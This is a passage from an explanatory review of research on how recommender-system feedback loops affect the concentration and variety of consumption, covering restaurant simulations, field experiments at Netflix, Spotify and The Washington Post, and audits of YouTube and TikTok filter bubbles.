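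The same team had drawn the opposite conclusion four months earlier. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) reported from the Amazon data that the loop increases individual diversity while reducing collective diversity. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the individual gain, with little change for light buyers. Filtering out light buyers could therefore overstate the average gain across all customers.

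The 2025 filter required a purchase in every month of the simulated period and kept 2,191 users. The 2026 paper's rule sounds more lenient but kept fewer than half as many, so at least one of the two descriptions is probably incomplete.

### Restaurants that lose all their visitors

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) has the control that the Amazon study lacked. In a simulation of city restaurants, it compared algorithms that retrained every week with copies that trained only once. The simulation used phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, and covered about three years with 4,000 simulated residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago).

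The residents kept their real schedules, but a recommender chose where they went on each food trip. It offered up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, and each venue could take at most 1.5 times its usual weekly number of visits from these residents. Retraining used the previous four months of visits, so a venue with no visits in that time could no longer be recommended. This works like an activity threshold of one visit. In the main simulation, residents always followed the recommendations, so an excluded venue had no way to regain visitors.

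The results for Boston show the share of venues that no simulated resident had visited in the previous three months, averaged over the last six months:

| Algorithm | Basis for recommendations | Offline nDCG@20 | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The person's own most-visited venues | 0.322 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | Venues with similar visitors | 0.308 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
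| UserKNN | Visits of similar people | 0.271 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

Across the four areas, 21% to 71% of venues were unvisited with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. Weng and colleagues calculated the part due to retraining as

(share unvisited with retraining − share unvisited without) / share unvisited with retraining

For UserKNN in Boston, this is (61.8 − 19.3)/61.8, or 69%. Across all areas and algorithms, it ranged from 55% to 75%. Retraining also raised the Gini coefficient of visits by 6% to 15%. A venue stays eligible through a quiet period if the model trains only once, but weekly retraining removes it permanently after a few quiet months.

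These losses did not show up in offline accuracy. ItemKNN was only 4% to 5% less accurate than UR-POI but left far fewer venues unvisited. Graph averaging can amplify popularity bias, yet LightGCN left 17.8% of venues unvisited, fewer than any algorithm in the table, though Weng and colleagues tested it only in Boston. Random choice among the venues within reach left 3% unvisited.

UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm, also kept people in familiar places, where they met fewer people from neighbourhoods with different incomes. By the study's measure, income segregation under UR-POI was 15% to 21% higher than in residents' real visits. UserKNN and Markov reduced segregation, partly by sending everyone to the same venues, so segregation could fall while more venues were lost.

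Losses were heaviest in quiet neighbourhoods. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a neighbourhood's activity was associated with 48% lower odds that a venue there would be unvisited. Lower-income neighbourhoods also lost somewhat more venues.

An "unvisited" restaurant would not necessarily close. The simulated residents are a small sample of each area's population, and many venues started with few visits from them. Other people in the location data kept visiting the same places as before. As the two-item example would suggest, losses were also smaller when residents followed recommendations only some of the time, because visits made for other reasons keep a venue in the training data.

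### What simulations can establish

A simulation can hold everything constant except one feature, such as retraining, and show whether that feature is enough to produce an effect. The size of the effect depends on rules that the researchers wrote:

| Simulation | Tastes | Choices outside the recommendations | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Change with each showing | None | In some runs |
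| Chaney and colleagues | Fixed | Some, through newly added items | Ten per round |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Not modelled separately from behaviour | None | None |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | Follow from past behaviour | 0% to 100% | None |
| Weng and colleagues | Represented by real past visits | None in the main runs | None |

Simulations that assume everyone follows recommendations leave out the search results, advertising and advice from friends that could bring an excluded item back. Simulations with a fixed catalogue leave out new releases that displace old favourites. None of the simulations lets sellers respond by cutting prices or advertising more. Some of these omissions probably exaggerate concentration, but others could hide it. For example, if popular sellers can afford more advertising, a model without advertising will understate their advantage.

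The people in the simulations are also unusually active. Weng and colleagues required at least 200 recorded visits per resident over six months, including visits to at least ten different food venues. A less active person gives the model less data and might get more generic recommendations, but might also use the service too rarely for the feedback loop to matter.

None of the five studies checked its simulated loop against what later happened on a real service, so they can't establish how much of the concentration in an existing market comes from its recommender. Real users may even behave in the opposite way to simulated ones. Weng and colleagues note that several simulations found rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity, while a randomised experiment at Spotify found the reverse.

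### Promoting less popular items

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy called tail-boost, which re-ranks an existing algorithm's candidates. If s is the algorithm's score for a venue and n is the number of residents who visited it in the previous four months, the new score is

(1 − λ)·s + λ·u, where u = 1/log(2 + n)

Both s and u are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. Suppose λ is 0.35. If the candidate with the highest s is also the most visited, it gets 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65. If the least visited candidate has a rescaled s of 0.5, it gets 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.675 and moves ahead.

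In Boston, the researchers chose the strongest tested setting that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. With UserKNN, that would reduce the share of unvisited venues from 62% to about 15%, with a 13.5% loss in accuracy. The accuracy loss measures how much worse the new list predicts old visits. The simulation could not test whether people would enjoy the restaurants less.

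They also tried xQuAD, which matches each person's list to the share of less popular venues in that person's history. With ItemKNN and UserKNN, the change in the number of unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7% fall to a 0.9% rise. Most people's histories contain few of the less popular venues, so matching those histories brings these venues few visitors. ΔGAP has the same limitation when used as a target, because a system could recommend items exactly as popular as those in each user's past and still leave much of the catalogue without an audience.

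### Random exploration and its cost

Another way to break the loop is exploration, or showing some items to learn about them even when others have higher predicted scores. In the two-item example, if the service shows the leader 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%, the trailing item gets five of the next 100 clicks instead of none. If items need at least 50 clicks to be eligible and the random choices ignore this minimum, the trailing item becomes eligible after about 200 clicks in total.

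Exploration doesn't reduce clicks in this example because the items are equally good. If users were only half as likely to click on the trailing item, showing it 5% of the time would reduce total clicks by about 2.5%. In a large catalogue, most randomly chosen items would match the user much less well than that, so services usually explore within a selected group of items.

Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, found little benefit from adding random candidates to Taobao's video feed. The candidates came from categories that a user had not seen in the previous 15 days. The number of newly discovered categories rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%, but neither change was statistically significant. The ranking model overestimated clicks by 14.7% for videos from unfamiliar categories, compared with 4.2% for familiar ones.

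The alternative Taobao adopted reuses videos that the ranking model scored highly in the past 30 days but that were never shown to the user. With these videos, newly discovered categories rose by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%. But the method can only help items that reach the ranking model and score well, not items that a threshold removes earlier. A category that is new to one user may be very popular overall, so these results do not show that niche videos gained exposure.

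The random version may have looked worse than it was, for two reasons. The random videos entered as candidates and still had to pass the usual ranking, so many probably never appeared on screen. The experiments also measured what users did during the test, whereas the benefits of exploration are supposed to come later, when the model has learned from the results.

Experiments at other video services suggest that the immediate loss of engagement from exploration can be small. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test on roughly ten million recent uploads. The engineers divided the uploads into ten parts and used 6% of user traffic to explore one of them. Overall engagement fell by 0.05%.

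The benefits of exploration are harder to measure. In an ordinary live experiment, both groups of users share one catalogue. If exploration helps the system discover a good video, the comparison group soon sees it too, and the difference between the groups disappears. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023) avoided this problem on a short-video platform by splitting the videos as well as the users. Each group could see only its own part of the catalogue. The researchers matched the proportions so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the videos.

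One group had places reserved for new and rarely watched videos. A video was no longer eligible for these places once it had enough positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the interactions it received afterwards. In this group, 119% more videos received over 100 positive interactions within seven days, and 58.5% more received over 1,000. Over three months, the number of videos that passed much higher thresholds, up to ten million interactions, rose by about half. Many videos had evidently lacked an audience because of low exposure, not low quality.

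Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger choice of videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time and with the share of videos hidden. The researchers infer that adding discoverable videos would increase that number. This is plausible, but losing videos that people already watch may hurt more than gaining unfamiliar ones helps.

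They also tested a method that explores mainly where the model's predictions are uncertain. It replaces each predicted score with a random draw around that score, with a wider spread when the prediction is less certain. Suppose the model predicts 0.30 for a familiar video, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.25 for a new one, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The new video then ranks above the familiar one about 31% of the time. If both standard deviations were 0.01, it would almost never do so.

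In a six-week experiment, this method raised positive interactions with recent videos by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on the age of the video. The number of topics that users responded to rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users also increased. But the method works at the ranking stage, so it can't help a video that never becomes a candidate. The reserved places could help such videos, because they had their own retrieval system for new and rarely watched videos.

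## Field experiments on popularity concentration and variety of consumption

Field experiments avoid the assumptions that simulations make about users, because a working service randomly assigns real people to different versions of its recommender. Large groups assigned this way are nearly alike in taste, habits and exposure to advertising, so a clear difference in what they watch, buy or read must come from the recommender.

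Researchers can measure variety for each person and average the results, but total concentration, such as the Gini coefficient of everything a group watched, is a single number per group. To estimate its margin of error, they recalculate it on many random samples of the group's members. This margin accounts for chance differences in who took part, but it does not account for how concentration might differ if everyone got the new version.

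The effect measured in an experiment can differ from the effect of giving everyone the new recommender, because the treatment and control groups usually share a catalogue and often training data. Suppose a new recommender would raise niche items' share of plays from 10% to 14% if everyone used it. If the control group's model also learns from the treated users' plays, the niche share in the control group might rise to 11%, and the measured effect would be 3 percentage points instead of 4. Splitting the catalogue as well as the users, as Su and colleagues did at Google, prevents part of this problem, but few experiments do so. Most experiments also last only weeks, which may be too short for a feedback loop to develop or for sellers to respond.

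### A sleep reminder that changed later recommendations

In one experiment, a brief change to the recommender had effects that lasted for weeks. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

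The campaign backfired. During its eight days, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The users' responses to the reminders then became training data. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in recommendations was 3.9% larger for treated users than for the control group, and the share of books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained the most were those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign.

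The lasting change in recommendations is good evidence of a feedback loop, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, one video of under 30 seconds raised late-night use by 93% among people who received it because of the bonus. That is hard to believe. The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between users with different levels of previous exposure were not statistically significant.

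The study did not measure variety within each person's feed or concentration across videos. Its published averages do allow a rough calculation for the 38 content categories, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ s_i²

The concentration index is 1 if one category has everything and 1/n if n categories have equal shares. In the weeks after the campaign, it was only about 0.05% higher for the treatment group, because some categories gained share while others of similar size lost it.

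A category can also be shown more often even as its share of recommendations falls. During the campaign, music's share of recommendations fell by 1.26%, but the number of music videos recommended rose by 1.15% because people used the app more.

Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, because the two groups shared a catalogue and training data.

### Opposite results for shopping and podcasts

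Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on variety and concentration. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, used an experiment at a large North American retailer with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Compared with no recommendations, collaborative filtering of the "customers who bought this also bought" kind made total sales more concentrated. The effect was larger when the algorithm learned from purchases than from product views, possibly because purchases are rarer and leave more products with almost no data. The variety of each shopper's purchases stayed about the same or increased. This resembles the diversity paradox found in some simulations.

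Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse at Spotify. Their two-week experiment in 2019 covered 852,937 premium subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". The control group got the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group got podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details.

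Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 28.9%. To measure one person's variety, the researchers used entropy over 13 podcast categories:

H = −Σ s_c · ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of the person's streams in category c. H is 0 for someone who listens to one category and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams equally between two. Among people who streamed any podcast, average H was 11.5% lower with personalisation, at about 0.55 compared with about 0.62 without it.

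This comparison is not fully random, because personalisation also raised the number of people who streamed podcasts by 36%. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast either way, and found a similar fall. But the listeners personalisation attracted averaged only about 1.5 podcasts each, too few to show much about how varied their listening would become. Category labels may also have affected the result. The researchers divided each stream equally among the podcast's categories, so someone who streamed a single podcast with four labels would have an entropy of 1.39.

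Total listening became less concentrated, with the Gini coefficient of the top 1,000 podcasts falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Listeners' category choices also became less alike. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the experiment. Spotify had fixed the recommendations in advance, so the results do not show the effect of repeated retraining.

### Whether a recommendation changes what people watch

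A system could recommend niche films to everyone without changing what they watch. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of individual recommendations on 1,006 MovieLens users over about six months in 2021. They randomised films instead of users. For each person, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. From each group, they randomly assigned one film to a set the site could recommend, one to a set it only asked about in surveys, and one to a set it withheld.

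By the stricter of two measures, users watched 1.2% of the withheld films, 1.4% of those in the survey set and 3.2% of those in the recommendation set, counting only groups in which the site recommended or asked about at least one film. Recommendations therefore did much more than remind people that a film existed.

The effect was about 2.5 percentage points smaller for films that users were most uncertain about than for those they were most certain about. Users also tended to be less certain about less popular films, so a recommendation may have a smaller effect for a niche film than for a famous one, though the researchers did not test this directly. They compared equally promising films for the same person, so they could not measure how a whole recommender affects one person's variety or total concentration.

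### Netflix's updated recommender

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a much larger experiment, with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the experiment, while the treatment group got the normal service, including every personalisation improvement Netflix released during the period. Netflix calls this a holdback experiment because it holds new features back from some users.

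The improvements changed the ranking models and their training, the weights given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, the rankers for particular parts of the interface, and the data used as inputs and training labels. None deliberately targeted titles by popularity.

The researchers ranked titles by their number of plays during the experiment and divided them into "superstars" (the top 5%), the middle tail (the next 45%), and the long tail (the bottom 50%). Both recommendations and plays shifted from the superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share hardly changed. The pattern was similar when they ranked titles using only the control group's plays.

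| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Total concentration therefore fell slightly. If 100 titles shared plays equally, a 1.2% fall in the HHI would be like adding one more title. The index gives most weight to hits. A title with 10% of plays adds 0.01 to it, while 100 titles with 0.1% each add only 0.0001 together. The index can therefore fall without any benefit to the long tail, as happened here.

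Each subscriber's viewing became more varied by a simple measure, because the number of different titles grew faster than the number of plays, which counts each episode of a series separately. The study does not report how evenly people divided their viewing or whether they watched more genres.

The extra viewing suggests that the new recommendations were useful. On the first day of viewing, subscribers watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if the title was shorter. But the share of started titles that met this threshold fell slightly, as did the share of positive ratings. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try additional titles that they were less sure to like. In further analysis, they could not establish whether the match between people and titles had improved on average.

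Their explanation for the shift to the middle tail is that the system falls back on a popular title when it cannot recognise that a user would prefer something else. For a less popular title j, the share of recommendations is

p_j · q_j

where p_j is the share of users who would like j best and q_j is the system's chance of recognising such a user. Suppose 40% of users would prefer a middle-tail title and 10% a long-tail one. If the system's chance of recognising them rises from 50% to 60% for the middle title and from 10% to 15% for the niche one, their shares of recommendations rise from 20% to 24% and from 1% to 1.5%. The hit's share falls from 79% to 74.5%.

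The model assumes that improvements add more correct recommendations in the middle than in the long tail, so it does not independently predict that result. The assumption is reasonable for a mature system with plenty of data, but a newer or smaller service might gain most from recommending its hits to the right people.

### Netflix with other algorithms

The holdback experiment tested only about two months of improvements. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of personalisation as a whole, using 2025 viewing data from about two million US subscribers and some 7,000 titles. They built a statistical model in which the chance of watching a title depends on the user's tastes, past viewing and whether the title is recommended. They used it to predict what people would watch if other algorithms filled the same recommendation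 slots.

These comparisons are simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment. Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of others. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened.

The predicted changes from replacing Netflix's recommender were:

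| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The two concentration measures give different results for the popularity list because the list moves viewing towards a few top titles, which greatly affects the HHI but can leave the Gini coefficient almost unchanged.

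The model also predicts that titles of medium popularity gain the most from being recommended to the right people. This agrees with the holdback experiment, although both studies come from largely the same team. The exact figures need more caution, because the matrix factorisation was basic and untuned, and the model assumes that users would trust a worse recommender as much as the present one. The study does not estimate how each alternative would change the variety of one person's consumption.

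### AI answers at The Washington Post

In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a search tool instead of a recommendation feed. For 38 days in October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to one of two versions of its site search. The 26,639 in the control group saw ordinary results. The other 10,922 also saw an AI-written answer above those results, with links to up to five articles.

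The researchers used a topic model to divide each article among 58 topics. They called the 14 topics that reached the most control readers "shared information". In the table, an opened article or displayed answer counts as one unit of reading. The effective number of topics is e^H, which equals 4 for someone who divides their reading equally among four topics.

| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
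|---|---|---|
| Units per reader on the 14 shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units per reader on the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Gini coefficient of topics, all readers together | 0.414 | 0.380 |
| Share of all reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |

Reading on shared topics rose by 69%, but reading on other topics rose by 95%. Shared topics fell from 50% to 46% of all reading, so reading across the whole audience became less concentrated. Individual readers also covered more topics.

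Much of this depends on counting every displayed answer as reading, even if the reader ignored it. The researchers assigned each answer the average topics of the articles it cited, so an answer that cites five articles on five topics counts as five-topic reading, while opening one of those articles counts as one-topic reading. When they counted only opened articles, the concentration of individual reading did not differ significantly between the groups, and the share of readers reached by shared topics fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%. Total article reading was still less concentrated with AI answers, so that result does not depend on how they counted the answers.

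The random assignment was also imperfect, because the proportion of readers who got AI answers varied by day and the groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results. A wider spread of topics does not necessarily mean a wider spread of articles or political viewpoints, which the study did not measure.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things:

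| Experiment | Comparison | One person's variety | Total concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Collaborative filtering or no recommendations | Same or higher | Higher |
| Spotify | Personalised or popular podcasts | Lower among listeners | Lower |
| Netflix holdback | Updated or frozen recommender | More titles | Slightly lower |
| Washington Post | Search with or without AI answers | Higher, counting answers | Lower |

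Whether a recommender appears to increase or reduce concentration can depend solely on what it is compared with. In Zielnicki and colleagues' simulations, Netflix's recommender produces an HHI (a measure of concentration) about 30% lower than a popularity list does but 3% higher than random recommendations do. The same algorithm might therefore make sales more concentrated at a shop that previously had no recommendations, though it would make them less concentrated at a shop that previously used a bestseller page.

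The catalogue and its audience matter too. The retail experiment had about 14 users per product, so the algorithm probably had little data on a typical product. Netflix has far more viewers per title, but even there the least popular half of titles gained almost nothing. Spotify's listeners were new to podcasts, but the system could use their music history to personalise its first suggestions. The unit of measurement also differs. Someone who listens to three true-crime podcasts has more variety than someone who listens to one if researchers count podcasts, but the same variety if they count only categories.

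The systems also differ in what they optimise. Spotify's model predicted which podcasts a person would follow, which may favour several similar podcasts over a mixed list. Netflix trains on plays, ratings and other signals that it expects to predict long-term membership. The retailer's algorithm linked products that the same customers bought or viewed, and such methods can favour bestsellers. No experiment changed only the objective while keeping the service and catalogue the same, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

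### Thresholds and filters in experiments

None of these experiments isolated the effect of a rating threshold or an activity filter. Netflix's changes to action weights and training labels came closest, because they affected what the model learned from each play or rating. But Netflix bundled them with other improvements, and the published results do not separate their effects.

Several experiments used activity rules to choose whom to study. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues invited only recently active MovieLens users with more than 100 but fewer than 3,000 ratings. Spotify admitted only people with no podcast history. Lee and colleagues measured individual variety only for readers with at least two articles or answers. These rules limit which users the findings describe, but they do not show what happens when a service removes inactive users or rarely used items from its training data.

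A service could test the effect of a minimum interaction count by randomly assigning users to copies of the same recommender that differ only in how many interactions an item needs to be included. Each copy would need its own training records and its own part of the catalogue, because otherwise clicks from one group could lift an item above the minimum in another. The experiment would also have to run long enough for new items to reach the minimum and for old ones to fall below it.

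## Audits of filter bubbles on video and social platforms

Outside researchers audit a platform's recommender by controlling or recording what an account does and comparing the recommendations it receives. They can't run field experiments on the recommender because they have no access to its software or to the full activity records. Most audits look at politics, misinformation or other sensitive content.

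### How outsiders test a closed system

A person's feed depends on the platform's software and catalogue, the person's past behaviour, and chance. Even accounts with identical histories get somewhat different recommendations.

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that imitate users. The researchers decide what each account watches, so hidden preferences can't explain differences between accounts. They also run several identical accounts to measure how much results vary by chance. The weakness is that the researchers invent the behaviour. They can learn how the system responds to a bot that watches 40 conspiracy videos in a row, but few people do that.

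Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a minor and an adult who had the same interests and differed only in age. TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos over ten days. EU law forbids matching advertisements to minors' interests, and TikTok did not do so with formal advertisements. But it did match other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, to the minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than it matched formal advertisements to the adults' interests.

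Researchers can also ask real users to donate records of their feeds. These records capture real behaviour, but a feed full of right-wing posts may reflect whom the person follows rather than bias in the recommender.

| Method | The algorithm's part | The user's part | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Response to a chosen behaviour | Set by the researchers | Visible in identical accounts |
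| Paired accounts | Response to one characteristic | The same for both accounts | Visible in repeated pairs |
| Donated data | Mixed with the user's choices, unless two versions of the same person's feed exist | Real | Averages out over many users |
| Counterfactual bots | Difference between following recommendations and following a real history | Copied from a real person | Visible in repeated runs |

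### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

The last method in the table comes from *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether YouTube leads people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. The study used data from the research company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022.

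For each of 125 viewing histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The others chose 60 videos by fixed rules:

- the top recommendation in the sidebar
- a random one of the top 30 in the sidebar
- a random one of the top 15 on the homepage

The researchers gave each video a score for the political leaning of its channel, with positive numbers for the right. The average was 0 and the standard deviation 0.08. They then calculated

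preference = score of the real user's videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive number means that the real person watched more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the differences were small. For the 93 histories with far-right viewing, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were more moderate than those the real person watched. This gap grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video in the learning phase. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. When the researchers scored videos by popularity instead, they found no consistent difference between YouTube's recommendations and what people watched.

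The second experiment measured how fast recommendations adjust when a user starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. After about 30 of the new videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos kept appearing there until the test ended, 90 videos after the switch. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

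Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that people with far-right histories would have watched more moderate videos if they had blindly followed recommendations. The real histories probably include videos that people found through recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. Comparing these histories with what people would have watched by following recommendations can't remove those influences, so the study's estimate of preference includes any earlier effects of the feedback loop.

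The sample also consists of active users, since only 4,583 of the panel's 48,026 YouTube viewers had watched the required 140 videos. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce what it calls borderline content.

### Misinformation audits

Earlier audits of YouTube were less reassuring. For *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021), Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues tested in March 2021 whether a user can get out of a bubble. For each topic, such as vaccines or the 9/11 attacks, ten bots watched 40 videos that promoted misinformation and then 40 that debunked it. The bots also ran five searches after every second video.

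The researchers scored each video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither. For recommendations they took the average. For search results they gave higher positions more weight. If x_r is the score of the result in position r and n is the number of results, the score of the whole list is

Σ x_r · (n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1)/2)

In a list of three results, a promoting video at the top followed by two neutral ones gives 3/6, or 0.5. The same video in last place gives 1/6, or 0.17.

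Watching debunking videos generally improved the recommendations and search results, though the amount varied by topic. In some cases, no bubble had formed in the first place. Compared with a similar audit from mid-2019, the results were worse for vaccines and partly worse for 9/11, but better for the moon landing and "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft spray chemicals on the population). The comparison can't show whether these differences came from changes to YouTube's algorithm or to the videos people uploaded. This matters particularly for vaccines, because the COVID-19 pandemic began between the audits.

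The two YouTube studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, recommendations adjusted when viewing changed. The misinformation audit shows what YouTube offers someone who watches only conspiracy videos, but it doesn't compare this with what that person would have watched without recommendations.

### Does a slanted feed change opinions?

Audits with bots can measure exposure, but not its effect on people's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that effect on 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

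In the first three of the four studies, participants watched one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately after. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

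The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives by 12. Opinions hardly changed. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the index, and most estimates did not differ significantly from zero. The exceptions were in the third study, where the slanted version made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

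The difference between the two versions was small, however. If people chose at random, the first choice in the slanted version would have a 75% chance of being on the same side as the opening video. Each new set of recommendations depends on the latest video, so the chance would fall to 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the next three choices. The average would be about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version, a difference of about half a video per person. The actual changes of 6 and 12 points correspond to a quarter of a video and half a video.

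The fourth study used a stronger treatment, removing the choice of videos and assigning people to sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This did not substantially change attitudes either. In the first three studies, moderates' opinions did shift depending on whether the researchers had started them on a liberal or a conservative video. That shift was two to three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the studies could reliably detect, so the questions could detect a change in opinion when there was one.

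The average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu, Hu and colleagues point out that their results can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small number of susceptible people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a mathematical model, simulations and experiments on hundreds of people. Its rankings changed as participants responded, whereas Liu, Hu and colleagues used recommendations collected in advance. The feedback loop may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

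Evidence that a feed has narrowed is therefore not evidence that users' opinions have changed. Narrow exposure can still matter by itself, for example if it keeps voters from seeing a candidate's reply to an accusation or a child from coming across videos in the family's language.

### Polarising topics on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts that posed as young Americans. The main runs took place in September 2025. Each account had an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and most took one side. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the account would be interested. If so, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. The accounts also responded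 to cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

Half of the 64 one-sided accounts first watched 25 cooking videos and 25 on their polarising topic. About 70% of the videos in their feeds soon matched their interests, but almost all of those were about cooking. Watching another 25 polarising videos after three days made little difference.

The other half started with only the polarising topic. There were eight accounts per topic, and over 15 days they saw these numbers of videos about it:

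| Topic | Videos |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos quickly rose to between 60% and 80% of the feed and mostly stayed there, except towards the end of the third and sixth days, when only about 20% of the videos matched the accounts' interests. On the other topics, cooking eventually took over. Because the accounts in the whole audit saw more than 80,000 different videos, labelling errors could noticeably affect the low counts for vaccines and climate change.

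The accounts' rule probably contributed to this shift. An account that sees two vaccine videos and ten cooking videos likes all twelve, which gives TikTok five times as much evidence of an interest in cooking as in vaccines. The next batch contains even more cooking. A person who cares about vaccines and only tolerates recipes would send different signals.

Popularity alone doesn't explain the differences between topics. Pecher and colleagues found that the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses, about 20 to 30 million. TikTok may deliberately limit subjects that attract misinformation, but the researchers could not determine this from their audit.

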